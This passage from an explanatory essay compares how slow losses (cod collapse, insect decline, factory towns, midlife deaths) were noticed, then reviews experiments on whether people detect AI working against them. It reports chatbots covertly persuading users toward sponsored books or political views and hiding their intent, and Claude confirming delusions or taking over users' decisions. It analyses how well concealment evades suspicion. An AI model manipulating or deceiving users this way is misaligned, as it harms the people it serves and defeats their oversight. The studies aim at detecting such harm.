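That conclusion depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among them, the detection rate in the example would be 50% rather than 33%. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients weren't significantly worse on any of them. Four of the measures counted only misconduct that had already been caught, so they could have missed a difference in hidden fraud. Two others are more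 reassuring because they estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's accounts, whether or not anyone has caught it.

The estimated detection rate also depends on what counts as fraud. The cases were mostly allegations that companies settled out of court, and closer scrutiny may have led to more accusations against innocent companies as well as guilty ones. The rate was 29% for securities fraud that auditors had exposed, 34% for corrections to published accounts, and 47% for securities fraud of all kinds. The best estimate is the average of the first two. The third is higher perhaps because new auditors had no special role in finding offences such as price fixing.

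Large public companies publish audited accounts, and lawyers can make money by suing them, so fraud may be easier to detect there than in most other institutions. A regulator of other institutions could make a similar estimate without waiting for a scandal by examining a random sample far more thoroughly than the rest and comparing how much wrongdoing came to light in each group.

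## How was slow ecological and economic displacement noticed in the past?

A regulator can compare a suspect firm with honest ones, but when a slow decline affects everybody in a place at once, the only comparison available may be with the past, which people misremember or never knew. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that his own profession had this problem, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. The next generation started with smaller stocks and did not count the earlier losses.

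In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues measured the effect among 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had declined steeply over about 60 years. The old fishers named about five times as many species as depleted as the young ones, and about four times as many fishing grounds. Some old fishers had caught 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common.

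Some of the difference in best catches would appear even without a decline, because someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. But fishers elsewhere show the same pattern. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older beach fishers recognized one shark species as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. The beginners therefore had no reason to be alarmed by its absence.

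### Deer and clam banks in New England

English colonists began to settle in New England in 1620, and many more arrived from 1630. Around 1642 Miantonomi, a sachem (leader) of the Narragansett, visited the Montauketts of Long Island to ask them to join a war against the English. He reminded them that their fathers had plenty of deer, turkeys and fish. He said the English had since cut down the grass and the trees, and "their hogs spoil our clam banks, and we shall all be starved".

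Miantonomi's speech survives in Lion Gardener's 1660 narrative, *So Must We Be One..., Otherwise We Shall Be All Gone Shortly*. Gardener, an English military engineer who helped foil Miantonomi's plan, got the speech from the Montaukett sachem, who had been away when it was given. The wording is therefore unreliable, and Gardener had a motive to make the Narragansetts sound dangerous. Still, it would be odd for an English soldier to invent a complaint about clam banks.

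The colonists could see the land changing too, but most of them saw the cleared woods as progress, while Native people saw the loss of a food supply. *The View from Walden* (Cronon, 1983) quotes a colonial historian who in 1653 credited God with turning a barren wilderness into a second England within a generation.

English law also did not recognize much of the loss. Cronon explains in *Bounding the Land*, a later chapter of the same book, that Indian villages held rights to use particular places for particular purposes, such as hunting, fishing or gathering shellfish. Massachusetts recognized Indian ownership only of land that Indians had cultivated or otherwise "improved", so if a hog ruined a clam bank, the colony did not count it as damage to anyone's property.

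Individual land deals could look harmless. When the villagers of Agawam made a deal with the trader William Pynchon in 1636, they kept their cornfields and the right to take fish, deer and nuts. They probably thought they were sharing the land. Most later deeds reserved no such rights, and English courts treated them as outright sales. Miantonomi himself had let the colonist Roger Williams graze hogs on two islands, an arrangement that Williams admitted was not properly a sale.

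A fuller list of the losses came much later, in 1855, when the writer Henry David Thoreau compared the country around his home with William Wood's description of Massachusetts in 1633. He found that bears, moose, deer, beavers and turkeys had all gone. He also wrongly concluded that fir trees had once been more common. Fossil pollen shows that hemlock had long grown there, and Cronon thinks the colonists had called it fir, spruce or pine. Cronon adds that the landscape of 1633 was not an untouched baseline, because Indians had been burning the woods to improve their hunting, and that some later changes would have happened without the English.

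This case fits a conflict of aims better than the other four do. The colonists wanted the land, and some argued openly that its inhabitants had no right to most of it. But the damage to the clams was a side effect of keeping hogs.

### Cod that trawlers could still find

Inshore fishers off Newfoundland set traps and nets near the coast and wait for cod to swim into them, while trawlers go out and look for the cod. Inshore catches in Labrador and eastern Newfoundland began to decline in 1982, and inshore fishers complained for years before anyone closed the fishery. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries for northern Atlantic cod* describes how, by the fishers' own reports, catch rates fell by 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets between 1980 and 1991. Over the same period, the fishers used finer mesh and bigger traps and left their nets in the water longer, so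 the number of fish near the coast may have fallen even more than the catch rates did.

In 1986 the fishers' association obtained a report from three university biologists on problems in the official science. The report appears in Memorial University Libraries' *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*. A federal task group then investigated and found no single cause. It listed possible factors, including slower growth of the fish and overfishing of local stocks by the inshore fishers themselves. Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the government department in charge, still praised the country's "phenomenal restoration" of its cod when it described these findings. The department was comparing the stock with a low point in the 1970s, after heavy overfishing by foreign trawlers, so its baseline had shifted too.

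Scientists estimated the size of the northern cod stock partly from how much trawlers caught for a given effort. This works if fish spread out evenly, but cod gather in dense schools that trawlers can find. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* examined catches by research vessels between 1981 and 1992. The share of tows that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%, while the share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Cod were becoming scarce in most of the area, but trawlers that found the remaining schools could still make large catches.

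Measurements that didn't depend on fishing crews could also mislead. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* reports that commercial catches, sonar surveys and research trawls all increased in the south while the stock as a whole declined. The study concludes that northern fish had moved south, partly because the cod had an unusually high capacity to produce natural antifreeze. The work on density found no such shift, so researchers disagree about this part of the explanation.

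The government closed the cod fishery on 2 July 1992, putting more than 20,000 people out of work. The Bangor Daily News reported that federal scientists admitted they had overestimated the stock by 100%. Some researchers blamed the collapse on unusually cold water. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) agree with those who think overfishing alone is the best explanation, but add that the cold may have crowded the cod together and made them easier to catch.

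This case fits a conflict of aims moderately well. Inshore fishers and trawler companies competed for the same fish, and the more the trawlers caught, the less was left for everyone else. But the companies also lost their fishery, which a sensible competitor would not have wanted.

### Cleaner windscreens and emptier traps

Many drivers remember scraping more insects off their windscreens in the past. Vogel (2017), in *Where have all the insects gone?*, quotes scientists who have noticed the change themselves but had no insect counts to support their memories.

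The counts came from the Krefeld Entomological Society, a German club of about 50 mostly amateur members. They began trapping insects in nature reserves partly by chance, because in the late 1970s and early 1980s local authorities wanted advice on managing the reserves. In 2013 they returned to a site they had trapped in 1989 and caught nearly 80% less by weight. They thought 2013 might have been a bad year, so they tried again in 2014 and got the same result.

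*More than 75 percent decline over 27 years in total flying insect biomass* (Hallmann, Sorg and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,503 of the society's samples from 63 protected sites. It estimated that the weight of flying insects fell by about 77% between 1989 and 2016, and by 82% in midsummer. The society had trapped at 37 of the sites in only one year, so the decline could have been false if the sites trapped later had always had fewer insects. The paper therefore repeated the analysis with only the 26 sites trapped in more than one year, and found a 76% decline.

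A midsummer decline of 82% over 27 years is about 6% a year, which is easy to mistake for an unlucky summer. At that rate, a naturalist who started watching in 2003 would have seen a fall of about 56% by 2016 and missed the earlier losses.

Germany's Red List of endangered insects gave little warning, because a species counts as extinct only when it has disappeared from the whole country. Vogel reports that Germany had lost just three bumblebee species, while the Krefeld region had lost more than half of its two dozen. Even a long series of measurements can miss a decline that happened before it began. British traps recorded no significant decline in insects in southern England between 1970 and 2002, but a decline of more than two-thirds in southern Scotland. James Bell, who runs the British survey, suggests that southern England may have lost many of its insects before 1970.

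Researchers still dispute the cause of the decline. Hallmann and colleagues found that changes in weather, land use and plant life could not explain it. They suspected intensive farming, since farmland enclosed 94% of the sites, but had no data on pesticides. In *Weather explains the decline and rise of insect biomass over 34 years* (2024), Müller, Hothorn and colleagues reanalysed the same samples with more detailed weather records and concluded that weather accounted for the whole decline and for a recent recovery. Hallmann and several colleagues responded in 2025 that the statistical models behind this conclusion were misleading and that there had been no recovery, according to Radboud University's *Nijmegen Ecologists Refute Insect Study in Nature*.

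Mühlethaler, Köthe and colleagues trapped insects in 21 reserves in 2020 and 2021 and also found no recovery (*No recovery in the biomass of flying insects over the last decade*, 2024). Two of the researchers belong to the Krefeld society, so the check is not fully independent. Both sides accept that the traps caught far fewer insects in 2016 than in 1989.

The insects' decline is a weak example of a conflict of aims. If farming is to blame, farmers were trying to grow crops, and the insects were in the way or merely nearby.

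### Factory towns after 2001

American manufacturing employed about 17 million people in 2000 and 14 million in 2007. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports to the United States grew quickly. Workers whose factories closed knew about it immediately. Their unions had campaigned in 2000 against giving China permanent access to the US market on normal terms.

The government published the number of manufacturing jobs every month, so anyone could see the national loss. The damage to particular towns was harder to see. National unemployment was below 5% in 2006 and 2007, and most economists expected people who lost factory jobs to find other work or move to where it was. Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Matthew Notowidigdo later found that the housing boom had masked the problem until it ended, by creating jobs in construction and other local industries. Total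 factory output also kept growing, but the economist Susan Houseman showed that most of this growth came from computers, where government statisticians count faster processors as extra output.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested the economists' expectation in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and used each one's initial mix of industries to estimate its exposure to Chinese competition. A town that made furniture was much more exposed than one that made aircraft. US imports might also have risen for domestic reasons, so the study used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's own growth.

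Between 1990 and 2007, places more exposed to Chinese imports lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people claiming benefits. Autor and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to these imports. In 2021 they reported that the effects had lasted until at least 2019, though the growth in import competition had levelled off around 2010.

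Other economists blame automation for more of the job losses, or put more weight on the gains from trade. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for lost factory jobs in places with many graduates, but not in much of the South and Midwest. Economists also can't measure the total effect on the country by comparing places, because every town bought cheaper goods and some gained export work.

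The towns could decline without anyone wanting them to. A shop that switched to a cheaper supplier was trying to save money, and so were its customers. This case only moderately resembles a conflict between rivals, but it is the closest of the five to the passive losing that Kulveit and colleagues expect from AI, in which competition makes people's work less necessary.

### Deaths in middle age

The death rate among white Americans aged 45 to 54 fell by nearly 2% a year in the two decades before 1998, then began to rise. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported the reversal in 2015. They found that the rate for non-Hispanic whites had risen from about 382 deaths per 100,000 in 1999 to 415 in 2013. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for much of the increase, which was largest among people with no education beyond high school.

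The estimated loss depends heavily on what death rate is assumed as the baseline. Case and Deaton calculated that 96,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2013 if the death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and 488,500 fewer if it had kept falling as before. Someone who looked only for a rising death rate would have missed most of the loss.

Some people had noticed parts of the problem earlier. Art Van Zee, a doctor in a Virginia coal-mining county, was warning about abuse of the painkiller OxyContin by 2000. In 2008 Majid Ezzati and colleagues reported that women's life expectancy had fallen significantly in 180 US counties between 1983 and 1999. But death rates were still falling among middle-aged Black and Hispanic Americans and among the elderly, and national life expectancy rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2013.

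Lack of data can't explain the delay, because the government had the death certificates all along. More than 100,000 people in this group died each year, so chance alone would typically move the total by only about 0.3%. When the death rate switched from falling by 1.8% a year to rising by 0.5%, the change should have stood out within a few years, even allowing for bad flu seasons. But nobody had drawn attention to this combination of age and ethnicity.

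Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach found a flaw in the 2015 figures. The average age of the 45-to-54 group rose as the baby boomers moved through it, which would have increased its death rate anyway. The corrected rate rose until about 2005 and then levelled off, because a continuing rise among women offset a fall among men. The correction makes the increase smaller, but the death rate is still far above what it would have been if its earlier decline had continued.

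Case and Deaton attribute the rise in deaths from drugs, suicide and alcohol to the long erosion of working-class jobs and communities. The economist Christopher Ruhm found that economic decline explained only a small part of the rise in drug deaths, and he attributes more of it to the drugs themselves. His explanation implies a more direct conflict of interest. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, earned more when doctors prescribed more of it, and a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. There is no comparable culprit for the suicides and alcohol deaths.

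### How long it took, and why

The dates in this table are approximate. The last date in each row is when the evidence made the decline hard to dispute, whether or not people agreed about its cause.

| Case | Decline began | First warning | Evidence that made it plain | Delay | Fit with a conflict of aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 1620s–1630s | Miantonomi, about 1642 | An old description compared with the later landscape, 1855 | Over 200 years | Strong: colonists wanted the land |
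| Northern cod | 1982 | Inshore fishers, by 1986 | Closure after the stock collapsed, 1992 | 10 years | Moderate: rivals for the same fish, but both lost |
| German insects | 1989 or earlier | Krefeld society, 2013 | Samples from traps, 2017 | At least 28 years | Weak: probably a side effect |
| US factory towns | About 2001 | Workers and unions, at once | Comparison of local labour markets, 2013 | 12 years | Moderate: competition without a plan |
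| US midlife deaths | About 1999 | Some doctors, by 2000 | Death records, 2015 | 16 years | Mixed: a drug maker gained from some of the deaths' causes |

In New England, Newfoundland and the factory towns, the first to notice were the people who made their living from what was disappearing. Nobody's living depended on the number of insects on a windscreen, and the clear warning of insect decline came from hobbyists with traps. Families knew whom they had lost in midlife, and some doctors knew why, but no one can observe a national death rate from a single town.

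Early warnings also tend to look more reliable in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1992 the presidential candidate Ross Perot predicted a "giant sucking sound" as a trade agreement with Mexico drew jobs out of the United States. Most later studies found that the agreement had little effect on total US employment, though it hurt some industries and towns badly. People who remembered Perot's warning therefore had good reason to doubt the unions' warnings about China in 2000. A complaint from people who depend on something is a good reason to investigate, but it can be a false alarm.

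Broad measures were often prompt but misleading. Manufacturing jobs were counted monthly and deaths annually, but unemployment and life expectancy figures combined people who were losing with people who were gaining, much as trawler catches combined a few dense schools with an emptying sea. Breaking the figures down by place or age would have revealed the losses sooner. But an analyst who checks hundreds of small groups needs a stricter statistical threshold, unless she already has a reason to suspect a particular group.

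Long independent records have also had mixed results. They showed that middle-aged Americans were dying at an unexpected rate and that traps in German reserves were catching fewer insects, but the causes remained in dispute. Canada had years of research surveys that did not depend on trawler catches, yet it set quotas too high until the cod were nearly gone. Autor and colleagues learned more from comparing hundreds of places than they could have from one long national series.

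Most of the useful records also existed before anyone asked the questions they were later used to answer. Wood described Massachusetts to inform English readers, officials routinely filed death certificates, and the Krefeld members kept their old samples because they found them fascinating. Martin Sorg, who looks after the society's collection, told Vogel that its members deeply regret not setting up more traps 20 or 30 years earlier.

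## Do people notice when an AI system works against their interests?

An experimenter can decide in advance who will be worse off and then ask people whether they noticed, whereas the Krefeld members could not go back and set more traps. Several research groups have run such experiments with AI systems since 2025. Together they tested whether people can tell that they are doing worse, that something is steering them, and that the steering benefits someone else.

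### Misjudging one's own speed

People should find it fairly easy to judge how an AI system affects something they experience directly, such as how long their work takes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one.

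Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The programmers had reported the time for each task themselves, but they still misjudged the overall effect.

Nobody was deceiving these programmers, and the AI tools were meant to help them. But each programmer did each task only once, with or without AI, so none of them could see how much the tool had slowed them down. The slowdown appeared only when METR averaged over many randomly assigned tasks, and even then its size was uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

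AI has improved a great deal since, and programmers who say it makes them faster may now be right. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten programmers from the original study and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some programmers from taking part.

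As everyone comes to rely on an AI system, researchers lose the non-users they need for comparison, which makes the system's effects harder to detect. They can instead compare two AI systems with each other. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer of two Claude models needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what people using the older one achieved in eight. This is strong evidence that AI is getting more useful, but it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

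Self-reports remain hard to interpret. In a spring survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI had added, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the earlier programmers had been.

### Worse deals that seemed fair

Unlike the programmers, participants in *Project Deal* (2026) could compare their results with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recruited 69 of its employees to trade their belongings through AI agents, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then haggled for them without human involvement.

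Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had seen all four sets of results and answered a survey.

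Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so a disadvantage of this size on every deal would have cost around $14.

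Anthropic's survey doesn't quite support its conclusion that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But opposite complaints can cancel out on this scale. If a seller with a Haiku agent thinks she got too little and rates her deal 3, and a buyer with a Haiku agent thinks he paid too much and rates his 5, the average is 4, the fair midpoint.

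A better test comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When asked to rank their results, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If they were choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time. But 28 people are too few to show whether users can't perceive the difference or perceive it only weakly. If 61% of all users would prefer the Opus result, as in this sample, a study of 28 people would have only about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant preference. Anthropic would have needed about 170 people to raise that chance to 80%.

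Participants also rated their satisfaction with deals by Opus agents 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from about −0.3 to 0.7. This suggests they did not reliably recognize that the Opus results were better, even when they saw both. Customers in a real market would see only one result, so they would have even less information to judge by.

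### A chatbot with books to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice an AI system that is deliberately set up to work for someone else, unlike a weak agent that loses its user money by accident. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Most participants did not know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

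Some readers used an ordinary search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the others, it was instructed to persuade readers to choose a sponsored book. One of these versions came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was instructed to hide what it was doing.

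Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether anything had steered their choices and, if so, towards which books. Each reader's accuracy score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| What readers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
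| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so the persuading chatbot changed a large share of readers' choices. Only 22.3% of readers who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 14.6% of those who used the concealing one. Those who became suspicious were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious at all.

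Some users would have been suspicious anyway. The published scores imply that about 10% of people using the neutral chatbot also reported bias, and most of the books they named were not sponsored. A complaint was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with the concealing chatbot as with the neutral one. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a chatbot was secretly selling something should raise that to only about 14% after hearing one user complain.

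The chatbots steered readers toward sponsored books largely by making the others sound dull. Adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them briefly and flatly were more closely linked to success than praise was. Readers may have missed this because it is hard to notice that a chatbot has said little about a book they might have loved, whereas a glowing recommendation can make them wary.

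The labels and warning didn't reduce the chatbot's influence by a statistically significant amount. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw which books were sponsored without realizing that the chatbot's arguments served the sponsor too. A more specific warning may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw manipulative passages highlighted during the conversation, along with the name of the tactic and an explanation of what the chatbot might gain from it. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective, and they rated its advice as more biased.

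In an early trial of that interface, one volunteer said they felt the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". People who feel this way might benefit a lot from being told which sentences to look at. But everyone in the main experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show whether the same warnings would also turn people against good advice.

How much the book chatbot harmed readers is debatable. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably about as good as the rest. Readers could give up their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than anyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. The experiment also took place in a single session, and readers spent none of their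 own money. They might have been more alert if they had been buying a pension, or if the chatbot had been pushing something worse than the alternatives.

### Feeling influenced without objecting

Asking people to rate a service is the usual way to find out what they think of it, but in Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), such ratings did not reflect a substantial change in behaviour. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three real but anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned before the conversation, and presented it as its own judgement.

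For half the participants, the system connected its arguments to their age, job, income and values. It used the same evidence and defended its assigned ranking in the same way for everyone. In the personalized group, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% in the other group. The personalized group also moved further towards the system's ranking. Yet both groups gave the system similar scores for quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability and two kinds of trust, and were equally willing to use it again. Both rated its answers at about 5.9 out of 7.

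The groups did differ on one question. People who got personalized arguments rated the system's influence on their decision at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. They had noticed the influence but did not hold it against the adviser. They may have inferred it afterward, because they answered this question just after ranking the companies again, when anyone who had switched could see that they had. The task had no correct answer, so none of them had an obvious loss to object to.

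A single conversation gives people little time to become suspicious. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gave 3,160 American voters access to a chatbot platform for three months. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary chatbot. For the next eight, some people's chatbots had instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

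The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Participants noticed the hidden persuasion slightly. They rated their chatbot 0.128 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.120 higher for seeming biased, than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. If these ratings follow bell curves, a random user of the persuading chatbot would score it higher for persuasion than a random user of the ordinary one would only about 54% of the time. Researchers would need nearly 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One person therefore couldn't conclude much from her own impression, and impressions, like the Uber drivers'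 records, become informative only when somebody pools them.

The persuasion also barely changed how people used the chatbot. They trusted it as much as before and sent about as many messages, though they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tracked only usage during those eight weeks would not have noticed a problem.

The participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. But Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. A less restrained chatbot might have persuaded more people and made more of them suspicious.

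### When people like what harms them

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the disadvantage. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms rather than the harms themselves.

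One AI model discarded conversations where the question hardly arose, such as most requests for help with code. A stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The frequencies in this table come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential harm | What counted as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or presents made-up information | 1 in 1,300 |
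| Borrowed value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against one's values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Problems were much more common on some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. In typical cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote every message a user would send in a courtship and specified when to send it.

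Severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating for false beliefs to one in 2,600 harmless conversations, half of the severe ratings for false beliefs would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The figures are best read as rough estimates of how common these conversations are.

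Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average. It helps explain these ratings that users had usually asked for the answers Claude gave them, such as whether they were right or what they should text back. Anthropic describes people as giving up their own judgement and Claude as going along with it.

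Ratings were below average where a user had apparently acted against her own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted. The researchers compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so the data can't quite show that people enjoy such advice until they act on it and discover their mistake. The result is also partly circular, because one of the main signs that a user had acted against her values was an expression of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and people who regret following advice are unlikely to rate it well.

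The exception was users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, in some cases by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. They kept giving high ratings. Unlike someone who regrets sending a text message, a person who still believes a delusion doesn't know that anything went wrong, so she has no reason to complain about the system that confirmed it, and her rating reflects how convinced she is.

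This becomes a bigger problem if developers train AI systems on users' ratings, because a thumbs up is only a proxy for helping people. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations to test one of the scoring models that Anthropic uses in training. Its scores neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized harmful answers. Among real conversations that users had rated, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in which users leave ratings.

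### What a person's own report can detect

Self-reports were unreliable in most of these studies, but how unreliable depended on the question. Whether people said they liked or trusted an adviser revealed almost nothing about whether it had influenced them. When investors and voters were asked directly whether it had influenced them, or had been trying to, their answers contained a small but real signal. A regulator who wants a survey to give early warning should therefore ask about influence directly, and should ask the same question of people who use a system known to be neutral, so that their answers can serve as the null model.

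Even with a good question, people can't tell whose interests the influence served. The investors knew that the AI system had swayed them, but not whether it had improved their decision. To learn that an adviser has a conflicting aim, people need information from outside the conversation, such as who is paying for it.

### What concealment costs

It is harder for an AI system to influence people unnoticed because the things that persuade them also tend to make them suspicious. Two of the experiments measured both persuasion and suspicion. This table compares the book chatbots with the neutral chatbot, and the arguments about basic income with conversations without instructed persuasion.

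| Method | Added influence | Added suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Book chatbot, persuading | 34 points more sponsored choices | About 13 points more people reporting bias |
| Book chatbot, persuading and concealing | 14 points more | About 5 points more |
| Basic income, one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| Basic income, eight hidden weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.128 standard deviations |

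Concealment cut both the book chatbot's added influence and the added suspicion by about 60%. The hidden arguments about basic income had roughly a tenth of the influence of the open conversation and aroused about a twelfth of the suspicion. So hiding did not give the chatbot much more influence for each person it made suspicious in either case.

Influence fell for different reasons in the two experiments. When Salvi and colleagues told the book chatbot to be subtle, it used its most effective techniques less: it described the other books more fully, attached fewer caveats to them and made less use of information about the reader. The political chatbot had to wait for people to bring up a suitable subject, and it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

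These comparisons are rough. Salvi and colleagues tested the concealing chatbot about three weeks after the ordinary persuasive one, on different people. The suspicion figures for the book chatbots rest on small differences. The hidden and open arguments about basic income differed in length and focus as well as in secrecy, so concealment can't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade. More capable models might also learn to hide their intentions without losing so much influence.

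An optimizer with enough users may not need much influence over each one. A shift of one percentage point is too small for any voter to notice, and the experiment couldn't rule out a true shift of zero. But if the shift is real, a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users could move half a million votes on a question like this one, enough to decide a close referendum.

The difficulty of concealment also protects people only from systems that have something to conceal. The Haiku agents in Project Deal tried to get the best deals for the people they represented and had no reason to hold anything back. Their users still got worse prices, with no signs of manipulation to notice.

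## Can the loss of human influence over society be measured?

People with the weaker agent in Project Deal could not see their disadvantage from their own deals, but Anthropic could by comparing everyone's. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment hope to detect a loss of human influence across a whole society in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of it for the economy, culture and politics.

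For the economy, "Gradual Disempowerment" proposes tracking AI's share of national income alongside labour's, and counting it separately from both labour and capital. It also proposes tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. For culture, it suggests measuring how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and how persuasive those systems have become. Its political indicators are the complexity of laws (a rough guide to whether people can understand them), AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and how far democratic methods such as voting still affect what happens.

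Some of these are much easier to count than others. Governments already publish labour's share of income, but nobody can count the decisions AI makes without first defining what counts as one. Suppose software gives a loan applicant a score of 580, the bank refuses anyone below 600, and an employee signs the letter. You could credit the decision to the software that scored her, the managers who chose the cut-off or the employee who signed. Depending on the definition it chose, the bank could report that AI makes all of its lending decisions or none of them, without changing how it lends.

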